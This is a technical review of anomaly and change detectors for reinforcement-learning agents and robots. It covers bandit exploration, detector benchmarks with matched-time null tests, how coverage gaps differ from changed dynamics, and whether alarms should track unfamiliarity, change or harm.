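Researchers have worked out the necessary amount of exploration for multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. If the averages never change, the agent can drop an arm for good once it has proved worse than another. If they can change, the agent has to try rejected arms again from time to time. Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*, explain how to limit the cost:

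- To confirm a change of size $\Delta$ in an arm's average, the agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ tries. Large changes are therefore cheap to check for.
- The agent can ignore changes smaller than the gap between a rejected arm and the best one, because they can't make the rejected arm the best.
- The tries have to be consecutive instead of scattered at random.

Confirming a change of 0.1 takes about 100 tries. If the agent tries the arm on a random 1% of steps, it needs about 10,000 steps to collect them, so it will miss a change that lasts only 5,000 steps. If it instead makes 100 tries in a row, starting at random about once every 10,000 steps, it tries the arm equally often overall but has about a 39% chance of completing a check during the change.

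*Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced ADSWITCH, an algorithm that uses these ideas. With $K$ arms, $T$ rounds and $S$ periods between changes, it loses about $\sqrt{KST}$ in total reward compared with choosing the best arm in every round, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, and ADSWITCH doesn't need to know $S$ in advance. The loss per round shrinks as $T$ grows, so in the long run an agent can watch for changes without losing much reward per round.

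*Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) likewise found that simple $\epsilon$-greedy exploration detects a change about as quickly as a method given the new distribution in advance. It leaves environments with states and transitions to future work.

A bandit agent can choose any arm at any time and compare that arm's new rewards with its old ones. The robot, however, has to travel to B and has no earlier data from B for comparison. If it explores B in long consecutive visits, as Auer and colleagues recommend, its forward-model CUSUM is especially likely to raise false alarms.

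According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), ADSWITCH tries rejected arms with a probability proportional to the square root of the number of changes it has detected. That is sensible if most detections are real. If the robot used this rule, false alarms in B could make it explore more, which would lead to more visits to B and more false alarms. After 100 false alarms, it would explore ten times as much as after the first. The same paper notes that ADSWITCH was published without simulations, so its practical performance was unclear.

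*DARLING* avoids this circularity because it checks for changes only in its scheduled episodes of random actions. A change in the learned policy barely affects which states and actions those episodes visit. The method also keeps separate records for each state-action pair, so movement between states doesn't look like a change.

The drawback is slow detection in states that random actions rarely reach. Suppose random actions reach a given state at a given stage in 1% of episodes, the agent has four actions, and one episode in 20 is used for detection. Each action in that state then gets one new observation per 8,000 episodes on average, or about six in a run of 50,000 episodes, the length of *DARLING*'s tests. *DARLING*'s guarantee assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart. Almost all of the test environments violated these assumptions,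 yet *DARLING* still earned more reward than the competing methods.

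## What detector benchmarks measure

To benchmark these detectors, researchers record an agent in a simulator, add a fault, and check whether the fault raises the scores. The agent almost always follows the policy that produced the training data, so its fault-free steps are mostly in states that the data covers well, like the robot's steps in area A. A good result shows that a detector can recognise faults in such states, but gives little idea of how often it would raise a false alarm in the unchanged area B.

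### Eight detectors and nine faults

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026. They trained one LunarLander policy, froze it and fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes. For each of nine faults, they recorded 20 episodes in which the fault began at step 166 of 500.

Five of the faults alter the finished recording, not the simulated flight. One adds noise to the readings, and the others set some readings to zero, shuffle some in time, shift them to a different range, or delay them by up to ten steps. The other four faults act during the flight. A stuck actuator repeats an earlier engine command, and "dynamics scaling" multiplies every movement by up to 2.5. The last two are variants of dynamics scaling: one applies only when the main engine fires, and the other builds up over 200 steps.

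PEDM, the ensemble that scores a step by its smallest error over sampled predictions, was the best detector for the three scaling faults. Its AUROC was 0.93 for constant scaling, 0.87 for gradual scaling and 0.64 for scaling tied to the main engine. A kernel density estimate, which measures only how unusual the lander's state is, was the best detector for the stuck actuator. It reached 0.92 because the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating this as a diagnosis of the actuator. An unusual but harmless manoeuvre through the same states would probably have scored just as high.

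### Clean episodes with a false label

Mittag and colleagues also ran a "null" test on episodes without faults. They labelled every step from 166 onwards as anomalous and computed the AUROC as usual. A detector that responds only to faults should score about 0.5.

| Detector | Null test, no fault present | Average over nine faults, matched by time |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Time-series features | 0.64 | 0.84 |
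| Kernel density | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| CUSUM | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Six of the eight detectors gave higher scores late in an episode even though nothing was wrong. The effect was largest in the Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart.

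The usual evaluation compares the steps after a fault with the steps before it in the same episode. If scores rise over time even without a fault, the detector gets credit for that rise. To remove this effect, Mittag and colleagues also record each faulty episode without the fault, using the same random seed. They compare the scores after the fault with the fault-free scores at the same time steps, which they call matched-time comparison.

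The matched comparison changed the ranking. Without it, the Lyapunov detector had an average AUROC of 0.90, close to PEDM's 0.94. With it, the Lyapunov detector fell to 0.54, seventh of the eight detectors, while PEDM stayed first with 0.87.

Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the null AUROC from the original and adds 0.5. This can overcorrect. A detector that scored every faulty step above every clean one would have an original AUROC of 1, but if its null AUROC were 0.68, its corrected AUROC would be 0.82.

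The robot shows the same effect if it spends the first half of every episode in A and the second half in the noisy area C. The squared residual has a null AUROC of 0.81, although the model has plenty of data in both areas and predicts both averages correctly. Matching by time compares C with C and gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Steps matched by time can still differ in state, because a fault that acts during the flight can send the agent somewhere its twin never goes. Suppose a fault pushes the robot into B for half of the steps that follow, while the twin stays in A. A detector that measured only coverage would rank the steps in B above all the twin's steps and tie on the rest. Its matched-time AUROC would be 0.75, even though it has no information about the dynamics.

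Khan and Šiljak addressed a similar problem in their slippery-floor test. The block moved further on the slippery floor, and fast motion is rarer in the training data, so speed alone could have caused the extra error. They therefore also compared steps on which the block moved about equally far on both floors. In the three groups with the most movement, the position error still rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6, compared with 2.79 overall, so faster motion can't explain the whole increase.

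### Drift over an episode and thin coverage

One possible reason for the drift is that the model has less data for later steps. Episodes begin in similar states and then spread out, so a late state may have fewer close neighbours in the training set. But the clean test episodes come from the same policy as the training episodes, so a null test can't contain a complete coverage gap like the one in B, except by chance. At most, some phases have thinner coverage than others.

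Sparse training data alone could produce an effect of roughly the right size. If the late part of an episode took place in an area with a single training transition, the residual there would have a variance of 2 instead of 1, and the null AUROC would be 0.61. An area with unlimited data and a noise variance of 2 would give the same result, so drift in the scores doesn't show that sparse data is the cause.

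The LunarLander results give conflicting evidence about whether training data was sparse late in the episode. Ensemble disagreement and the Mahalanobis distance, which often indicate thin coverage, both rose late in the episode. The kernel density detector, which measures the amount of nearby data more directly, had a null AUROC of 0.38 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.49). By that measure, later states were more typical of the training data than earlier ones, perhaps because a lander at rest stays in almost the same state for many steps.

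Contact with the ground, which Mittag and colleagues mention, could also cause the drift. A landing is hard to predict even with good coverage, because a tiny difference in height decides whether a leg touches the ground on this step or the next. Researchers could test the two explanations by fitting the same model to 300 episodes instead of 30. Errors from sparse data should shrink, while errors from noise or an overly simple model should mostly remain.

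### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The follow-up from November 2026 used fifteen detectors, six environments and ten separately trained policies per environment. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues checked whether each fault had a stable effect that grew with its strength. Of the 54 fault-environment combinations, 39 passed, and only four faults passed in all six environments.

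The main ranking uses these four tests. Three corrupt the recorded observations, and the fourth is the stuck actuator. When the actuator is stuck, the log contains the command rather than the action the machine carried out, so the same recorded action now leads to a different result. None of the four tests changes the simulated physics.

In the null test, which compared two sets of clean steps, eight of the fifteen detectors still separated the sets, including PEDM and the two-model detector that Mittag and colleagues had designed. The other seven did not. These included ensemble disagreement and the "occupancy" score for unusual state-action pairs, which is some evidence against sparse training data as the general cause. The plain error of a single forward network did not separate the sets either, so the drift also depends on how a detector turns errors into scores.

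The choice of evaluation also changed how much one part of the researchers' own design appeared to help. Giving the models the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no matching, but the gain was 0.010 with matched times and ten policies per environment.

Two other parts of the design had clearer effects. Averaging the last 20 scores raised the AUROC by 0.040 and delayed detection by about four steps. Calibrating each time step separately raised the AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by about 16 steps. The gain in AUROC was small because the matched comparison already provides most of the benefit of calibration. Drift still delays an alarm with a single threshold, because high scores late in clean episodes raise the threshold for the whole episode.

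Dynamics scaling passed the checks in three environments: LunarLander, Acrobot (a two-part pendulum that has to be swung up) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The table gives the matched-time AUROC for this fault.

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, states only | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Kernel density, states only | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
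| Error of one forward network | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| PEDM | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

In Acrobot, the states looked almost normal after the change, and the forward models detected the change from the transitions. This is good evidence that they can detect changed dynamics when the states are familiar. In Breakout, both detectors that use only states did better than PEDM. The fault there acts on the observations rather than on the game's full state, so it probably produced images that never occur in normal play. A high score for the same fault can therefore reflect changed transitions in one environment and unusual states in another.

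Earlier benchmarks raise the same concern. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that summarises each state variable over a short window with two numbers, its mean and the similarity of its earlier values to the latest one. The detector uses no forward model and no actions, yet it matched or beat more complex detectors on standard tests, with an accuracy about 5 percentage points higher on average. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of anomaly affect trajectories in similar ways. The tests may also reward a detector for noticing unusual observations, whatever caused them. The four earlier benchmarks they describe all corrupt readings or actions, or alter the physics. They mention no test in which an agent enters an unfamiliar but unchanged place.

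### Occupancy under a frozen policy

By itself, the occupancy score had an average AUROC of 0.86, ranking tenth of the fifteen. Adding it to the two-model detector lowered the AUROC by 0.001 and delayed detection by almost five steps.

The result is weak evidence about an exploring agent, because all the clean steps came from the frozen policy with a small amount of random action. Few of those steps can have been in unfamiliar places, so the test could hardly show whether coverage information prevents false alarms.

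Suppose the robot's faulty steps come from area A after the drift there has changed from 0 to 3. We can compare three detectors: one uses only the residual, one adds a large bonus for low coverage, and one subtracts a large penalty for low coverage.

| Detector | Clean steps all in A | Clean steps half in A, half in B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Residual plus a bonus for low coverage | 0.97 | 0.48 |
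| Residual minus a penalty for low coverage | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A benchmark that draws its clean steps only from A can't distinguish the three detectors. When half of the clean steps come from B, the bonus makes the detector slightly worse than chance, while the penalty makes it almost perfect. Mittag and colleagues tested only the bonus. The penalty would score worse if B could change too, because the detector would miss the change there.

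*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) points out that if the policy and the environment are both deterministic and the policy stays fixed, new states suggest that the dynamics have changed. In such a test, a coverage score can be a valid change detector. The inference fails once the agent explores, because its own choices can then take it to new states.

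### Separate scores for rare states and altered environments

Prashant and colleagues come closer to separating sparse training data from changed dynamics. They define "state-based" anomalies as states where the agent is uncertain because of its training, and "environment-based" anomalies as changes in the transition or reward function. They report a separate score for each.

The detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs). Each network compresses the next state into a few random variables and then reconstructs it, given the current state. Reconstruction is usually accurate for transitions that were common in training. A large error can therefore come from either a state that was rare in training or a changed environment, and the detector raises the same alarm for both.

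In each of four simulated environments, Prashant and colleagues ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered parameters, such as gravity or mass. They compared their detector with several others, including DEXTER, which looks for unusual patterns in windows of recent observations, and UBOOD, which uses the agent's uncertainty. The table shows their main AUROC results.

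| Environment | Rare states: CVAE | Rare states: UBOOD | Altered environment: CVAE | Altered environment: PEDM | Altered environment: DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Ant | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Pendulum | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CartPole | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The CVAE detector was the best of the three at detecting altered environments, although its lead over PEDM was small in Ant and Pendulum. It was about as good as UBOOD on rare states, with a clear lead only in Ant.

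The rare-state test compares frequently visited states with predictable outcomes to rarely visited states with highly random ones. For the robot, this would mean comparing A with an area as unfamiliar as B and as noisy as C. The squared residual would reach an AUROC of 0.81 from the noise alone, so a good score doesn't prove that the detector responds to missing data.

Prashant and colleagues leave the rare-state results for PEDM and DEXTER blank, explaining that these detectors were not designed to detect rare states and that it would be inappropriate to judge them on it. That is reasonable for a ranking, but an operator still needs those numbers, because a detector of changed dynamics will meet rare states during deployment whether or not its designers planned for them. If PEDM scored 0.9 on rare states, it would be likely to raise many false alarms about changed dynamics, while a score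 near 0.5 would be reassuring. UBOOD is supposed to find unfamiliar states, so a score of 0.9 would be good for it and a score near 0.5 would be bad.

### What clean data can guarantee

Prashant and colleagues say that their calibration guarantees a chosen rate of true detections. Calibration on clean data can normally guarantee only a limit on false alarms. Suppose engineers sort $n$ clean scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold. If a new clean score is exchangeable with the old ones and there are no ties, then

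$$P(\text{new clean score} > \text{threshold}) = 1 - \frac{k}{n+1} .$$

This is true for any distribution of scores, but only until the agent starts to explore. The formula also doesn't cover scores after a change, which the engineers have not seen. In area A, a threshold of 3 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The same threshold detects 0.6% of steps if the drift changes to 0.5, 50% if it changes to 3 and 99.9% if it changes to 6. The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate for the dormant changes that Nguyen and Huynh describe, which leave the agent's trajectories unchanged.

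Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors that had nearly the same alarm rate on clean steps. Average detection delays still ranged from 11 steps for their two-model detector to 225 for the Lyapunov detector.

The threshold rule that Prashant and colleagues use can ensure a high detection rate only by also flagging most clean transitions. They choose a small number $\delta$ and set the threshold so that a share $\delta$ of clean errors fall below it. For a single network with $\delta = 5\%$, about 95% of clean errors are above the threshold, so the detector flags about 95% of clean transitions. If changed transitions always produce errors at least as large as clean ones, it also flags at least 95% of changed transitions.

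Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate leads to many false positives. To reduce them, their detector raises an alarm only if all five networks have errors above the threshold, which also makes detections rarer. If the five errors were independent, the share of clean transitions with an alarm would fall from 95% to 77%, and the guaranteed detection rate would also fall to 77%. Without any assumption about how the errors depend on one another, the guaranteed rate would be only 75%.

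The assumption that anomalies produce larger errors can also fail. Mittag and colleagues note that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalous inputs as accurately as normal ones. None of this affects the AUROC results, which do not depend on a particular threshold.

### The missing two-by-two experiment

A direct test would include familiar and unfamiliar regions, each with changed and unchanged dynamics. The table shows how often three detectors would raise an alarm for the robot. The second detector divides the residual by the model's uncertainty, and the third raises an alarm wherever there are no training data.

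| Detector | A, unchanged | A, drift 0 to 3 | B, unchanged | B, drift 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 3 | 0.3% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Normalised residual above 3 | 0.3% | 50% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| No training data | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Standard benchmarks compare normal dynamics in states the training data covers well with changed dynamics in a mix of well-covered and sparsely covered states, depending on where the fault sends the agent. They don't test normal dynamics in sparsely covered states, so nobody can tell from the results whether a detector responds to the change in dynamics or to the unfamiliar states.

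No published study appears to have reported all four cases. Khan and Šiljak tested changed physics and unfamiliar actions, but their main results don't include the two together.

Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, tested a detector on familiar and unfamiliar faults in a real robotic crane. The detector combines the error in predicting the crane's next state with the shift in the crane's estimated physical properties. They recorded 240 runs, including 80 normal runs and 120 in which they slowed one motor to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The first two speeds were within the range of the simulated training data, and the last two were outside it. The operators did the same task in the normal and faulty runs, so there was no separate test of a healthy crane in an unfamiliar region.

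The robot monitor in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) already produces the separate outputs that the experiment would need. It uses its anomaly output only when the robot is in a known region. Elsewhere, the robot continues under human supervision and collects more training data.

The experiment would be fairly easy in a simulator. In LunarLander, for example, researchers could remove every transition in the right-hand third of the screen from the training set, then start episodes inside and outside that region, with and without a fault. They could match state and action as well as time by resetting the simulator to the same state and repeating the same action under both sets of dynamics. The detectors in OOD-RL-Bench score stored recordings, so they could process the new episodes without modification. Restoring 1% or 10% of the removed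 data would show how quickly performance recovers.

Benchmark designers should also repeat the test with several versions of the physics in the removed region. With only one version, a model might extrapolate correctly by chance, and the test couldn't distinguish that from skill.

In the robot example, suppose the drift in B varies between versions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and any change adds another random amount with the same mean and standard deviation. The model has learned the old drift in A and predicts 0 in B. The table gives the highest AUROC any detector could reach from the residuals.

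| Area | One step | Average of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, 10,000 training transitions | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| B, no training transitions | 0.60 | 0.61 |

More observations make a change much easier to detect in A, but barely help in B. A detector that scored well above 0.61 in B would need another source of information, such as a physical law that connects the two areas.

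## Whether unfamiliarity and change should raise the same alarm

When the robot raises an alarm in area B, the drift there may have changed last week or may always have been 3. Researchers disagree about whether a detector needs to distinguish these cases. Some think a single alarm is enough, because the policy is untested either way. Others want separate alarms, because engineers have to repair the model differently in each case. Still others think an alarm should warn of harm, and that neither unfamiliarity nor change matters in itself.

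### One alarm for an untested policy

The argument for a single alarm has four steps:

1. The policy learned how to act from its experience in training.
2. A large prediction error shows that the current situation differs from that experience.
3. A learned policy can behave unpredictably in such situations.
4. The robot should therefore stop or ask for help after a large error, whatever caused it.

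Domberg and Schildbach argue this way in their first paper. They want a deployed policy to act only in regions it knows well, and they suggest an emergency stop when the world model's prediction error passes a threshold. They assume that where the model predicts badly, the policy also lacks the experience to act well, because both learn from the same data.

Prashant and colleagues also want one detector for both their state-based case, such as area B, and their environment-based case, such as the changed area A. The state-based case includes states where outcomes are so random that the agent's choice of action hardly matters, so the noisy area C belongs to it even though the training data cover C well. To include such states, they compare each outcome with the average outcome in training. Comparing the old and new transition probabilities would show nothing unusual in C.

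But they suggest a different response to each case. The agent should avoid states where it is uncertain, and the operator should halt the system if the environment has changed. The operator can't tell from a single alarm which response is right or whether more data would help, as it would in B but not in C.

A more basic objection is that the model's errors are an unreliable guide to the policy's competence. Domberg and Schildbach's real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one, so the model kept mispredicting vertical speed, but the quadcopter still flew its course. A model can also predict correctly by luck where the policy has no experience. If the reason to stop is that the policy is untested, the alarm should depend on coverage as well as on prediction error. Domberg and Schildbach accept that an error doesn't directly measure safety, and suggest giving more weight to errors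 that are hard to correct, such as a car's sideways movement.

Defenders of a single alarm can reply that a robot has to choose its next action before anyone can investigate the cause. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) separates three timescales: immediate decisions, a whole episode, and the long cycle of collecting data and retraining. The same first response can serve for both unfamiliarity and change, as long as it is safe and engineers diagnose the alarm before they retrain. In the paper's example, a delivery drone must not make its emergency landing on a busy road.

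### Separate alarms for different repairs

The case for separate alarms starts from what happens to the data afterwards:

1. After a coverage gap, the old data are still correct, and the engineers only need to add to them.
2. After a dynamics shift, some of the old data are wrong, and predictions may fail even in familiar places.
3. The engineers should therefore keep all the old data in one case and set some aside in the other.
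4. They can't do this reliably if the alarm doesn't distinguish the causes.

Suppose the engineers collect 100 new transitions where the alarm went off and then retrain the robot's model. The table shows how well the retrained model works in A.

| Cause of the alarm | Old data | True drift in A | Predicted drift in A | Steps in A with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training data from B | Kept | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
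| No training data from B | Discarded | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Drift in A changed to 3 | Discarded | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Drift in A changed to 3 | Kept | 3 | 0.03 | 49% |

If the engineers mistake the coverage gap for a shift, they throw away 10,000 correct transitions and move the gap from B to A. When the robot returns to A, it raises another alarm after about two steps. If they apply the same rule again, they discard the data from B and move the gap back there.

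If the shift is mistaken for a coverage gap, the old transitions stay in the training data. They outnumber the new ones by 100 to 1, so the prediction hardly moves. The robot would need 20,000 new transitions to bring the prediction up to 2, which would still be wrong by 1.

A wrong diagnosis can also mislead the operator about other areas. Suppose a worn joint has raised the drift by 3 in both areas, and the first alarm goes off in B. An operator who blames sparse data might send the robot back to A, where the model had always been accurate. After ten steps there, the robot would be an average of 30 units from its predicted position.

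In this example, wrongly discarding data is the less harmful mistake, since four new visits to A would remove most of the false alarms there. Discarding a real robot's data can do much more harm. In their follow-up, Domberg and Schildbach trained a simulated four-legged robot for 25 million steps and a model car for 10 million, then retrained them after each alarm on new transitions only. The networks keep their learned weights, so they don't lose their old skills at once, but they can forget them as training continues.

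Domberg and Schildbach accept this risk because they assume that anything in a robot's surroundings can change. They argue that if their car had kept training on old data after they put socks on its wheels, it might have taken longer to stop cornering too fast. The car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to the socks, compared with about 40,000 for the move from simulation to the real track.

Keeping old data can also cause errors. In the two-goal experiment by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, an agent with a large store of old data still estimated the first goal's reward at about 2.5 after that reward had fallen from 4 to 1.

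Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues delete old data only near new data. Their rule supports an objection to separate alarms, because it works without diagnosing whether training data were sparse or the dynamics changed. But the rule only corrects places the agent has visited since the change. After a joint wears out, the old transitions from everywhere else are also wrong, and they stay in the store. The rule also needs a measure of which states are close together. The researchers learn this measure early and then keep it fixed, and they say it would need updating if the dynamics changed.

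Separate alarms have another problem in B, where no detector can identify the cause from the robot's recorded transitions. A detector that had to choose between "gap" and "shift" would be guessing. Without that requirement, it could report that the area is unfamiliar and leave open whether the dynamics have changed.

### Harm as the test

The third position sets aside the cause of the error:

1. The purpose of an alarm is to prevent harm.
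2. Many unfamiliar or changed situations are harmless, and some familiar ones are dangerous.
3. The detector should therefore raise an alarm when harm is likely, whether or not the situation is new.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes a similar argument about neural networks in general. It finds that the best detector of unfamiliar data is not always the best detector of a network's mistakes, and recommends judging monitors by the mistakes they catch. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) also ties alarms to task performance, in robots. Its method trains a policy with a guaranteed limit on the policy's average cost and raises an alarm when the costs in new environments violate that limit, so changes that don't affect the task don't trigger it.

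*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) studies how well detectors of unknown situations predict harm. It lists three causes of unknown situations: a change in the environment after training, a lack of exploration during training, and insufficient learning, for example because the model is too small. It calls the last two "known unknowns" because engineers could have discovered them in the training environment. Its experiments focus on changes in the environment after training.

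Under their strictest definition, anything that did not occur in training is unknown. This allows strong safety claims but leaves no room for generalisation. The other definitions depend on similarity to training:

| What must be similar | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The current state | Ignores how one state leads to the next |
| The whole trajectory | A path of familiar shape in a new place can seem less similar than a differently shaped path nearby |
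| The process that generates the data, for example as a forward model predicts it | Usually too complex to estimate in full |
| The context, such as friction | Doesn't capture meaning |
| The meaning, such as the type of object | No general method measures it |
| The expected future reward | The reward is usually unavailable after training |
| The task | Two tasks can involve very different states in the same environment |

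Which of the robot's areas counts as unknown depends on the definition. If "unknown" describes the current state, B is unknown and A is known, even after A's drift changes. If it describes the process, A becomes unknown when its drift changes, but B is not unknown because it still follows its old rule.

Haider and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. They froze the policy and ran 100 episodes in the original environment and in each of five altered ones. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

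They then replayed the critical episodes, stopping the arm earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. The last column shows how many accidents they could prevent this way.

| Alteration | Successful episodes | Critical episodes | Preventable by stopping the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
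| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box starts near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 |

Even a change that detectors should notice is often harmless. With the heavy box, 70 of the 100 episodes had no critical event. Stopping the arm could not prevent 41 of the 68 accidents with the moving box, which weakens the case for a single emergency response. Where stopping worked, the arm had to stop an average of 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the alteration.

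Two of these tests resemble the two causes in the robot example. A box near the edge of the table is in an unfamiliar place but obeys the same physics, while a heavier box changes the result of familiar actions. PEDM, the forward-model detector, had nearly the same AUROC for the edge (0.77) and the heavy box (0.78), so a forward model's score alone would be a poor way to tell these two cases apart. A detector that measured only the distance to the nearest training state scored 0.83 for the edge and 0.76 for the heavy box. The comparison is rough because Haider and colleagues labelled every step with the heavy box as anomalous, even those before the arm touched it.

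Haider and colleagues tested three detectors, whose average AUROCs across the five alterations were 0.89 to 0.90. They then set each threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores and counted an alarm as successful only if it came early enough to prevent the accident. The table shows the results for PEDM.

| Alteration | Critical episodes with a timely alarm | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
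| Larger box | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 29% | 100% |
| Average | 65% | 81% |

With the box near the edge, PEDM raised a timely alarm in 9 of the 12 critical episodes but also raised a false alarm in about 46 of the 88 harmless ones. The other two detectors did worse on average, with timely alarms in 52% and 55% of critical episodes and false alarms in about 85% of harmless ones. Haider and colleagues call this kind of detection "overly sensitive but not very specific".

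The threshold causes part of the problem. If each step has a 1% chance of an alarm and the steps are independent, 39% of ordinary 50-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm. The two columns also have different timing rules, since a useful alarm has to meet a deadline while a false alarm counts at any time. Pooling several steps might reduce the false alarms, but it would not separate dangerous unfamiliar situations from harmless ones.

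**Predicting harm in unfamiliar places.** A detector that responds only after harm occurs may respond too late. But predictions of harm also come from training data, so they are least reliable where the robot has no experience. In B, the estimated chance of an accident would be as much a guess as the predicted drift.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, avoid relying on such estimates. Their robot asks a person for help whenever the state is unfamiliar. In familiar states, it asks only if it seems unlikely to complete its task. To measure unfamiliarity, they train several policies on resampled demonstrations and compare the actions the policies choose. A separate network estimates the chance of success.

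They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to place a ring over a peg. After training with both tests, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts on its own, compared with 49 when they removed either test. When the trained robot could ask for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 without the unfamiliarity test and 18 without the risk test.

The environment never changed in these experiments. If the dynamics change, the risk estimate can be wrong in familiar states too, because it reflects the old dynamics. A robot that has crossed A safely 10,000 times would still rate A as safe just after the floor became slippery. A harm detector therefore still needs to check whether the robot is in a familiar state and whether recent outcomes contradict the old data.

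Testing only for harm would also miss changes that matter for maintenance. A joint that the current task doesn't use can wear out without causing harm, but engineers would want to know before assigning the robot a new task. The system could record such a change without interrupting anyone.

### Three outputs instead of one alarm

A detector could give three outputs, each calling for a different response. Prinster and colleagues similarly want a monitor to identify the cause of an alarm so that operators know how to recover.

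| Output | Immediate response | Old data | Next step for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and consistent | Continue | Keep | None |
| Unfamiliar | Slow down, turn back or ask for help | Keep | Collect data under supervision, and check predictions again in familiar places |
| Familiar and contradicted | Stop, or switch to a controller that doesn't rely on the model | Set aside until someone has checked them | Inspect the robot and test other familiar places |

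"Unfamiliar" covers both small and large residuals, because neither is strong evidence about change when there are no old data. The supervisor should still see the residual. A large one in B shows that the model is wrong there now, so the robot should not use the model to plan in B.

The output "familiar and contradicted" needs the most evidence, because it may lead engineers to set aside good data. The detector could require two residuals above the threshold within 20 steps. This would happen in about one 20-step period in 750 in the unchanged A, and in almost every such period after the drift changed to 3. But if the coverage measure wrongly classifies B as familiar, repeated large residuals there will still look like a contradiction.

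The three outputs would also make the most serious alarms more trustworthy. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps, 1% follow a real change in A, and the robot spends a tenth of the others in B. With a single alarm, the detector raises it on 569 steps, and only 9% of these alarms are true. If the detector reports B as unfamiliar instead, it raises an alarm for contradicted data on 74 steps in A, and 68% of these are true. The robot also spends 990 steps in B, so if each visit lasts ten steps and the detector sends one notice per visit, the supervisor receives 99 notices.

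**The supervisor's attention.** Hospitals have long experience with frequent alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of published studies, links alarm fatigue to mistrust, delayed responses, and staff who turn alarms down or off. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports an average fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses who said fewer than 30% of their alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who put the share above 70%. The nurses were surveyed only once, so the results don't prove that unnecessary alarms caused the fatigue. Tired nurses may also judge more alarms unnecessary.

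*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* describes a problem much like that of a robot with one alarm for both unfamiliarity and change. When breathing, oxygen and heart problems all trigger the same sound, staff first have to work out which problem set it off, and then whether a second alarm is a repeat or a new event. The study recommends a different sound for each type of problem.

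Driving studies disagree about whether drivers respond less to unreliable warnings. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. Some earlier simulator studies it cites found that false alarms made drivers less likely to respond, while others found little difference.

The number of interruptions can matter as much as the total time a person spends helping. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on a supervisor as

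$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. Suppose the robot needs help for 100 steps in B and each switch costs 10 steps. Twenty interventions of 5 steps would cost 300 steps of the supervisor's time, but two of 50 steps would cost only 120. One notice per visit is therefore better than an alarm every few steps.

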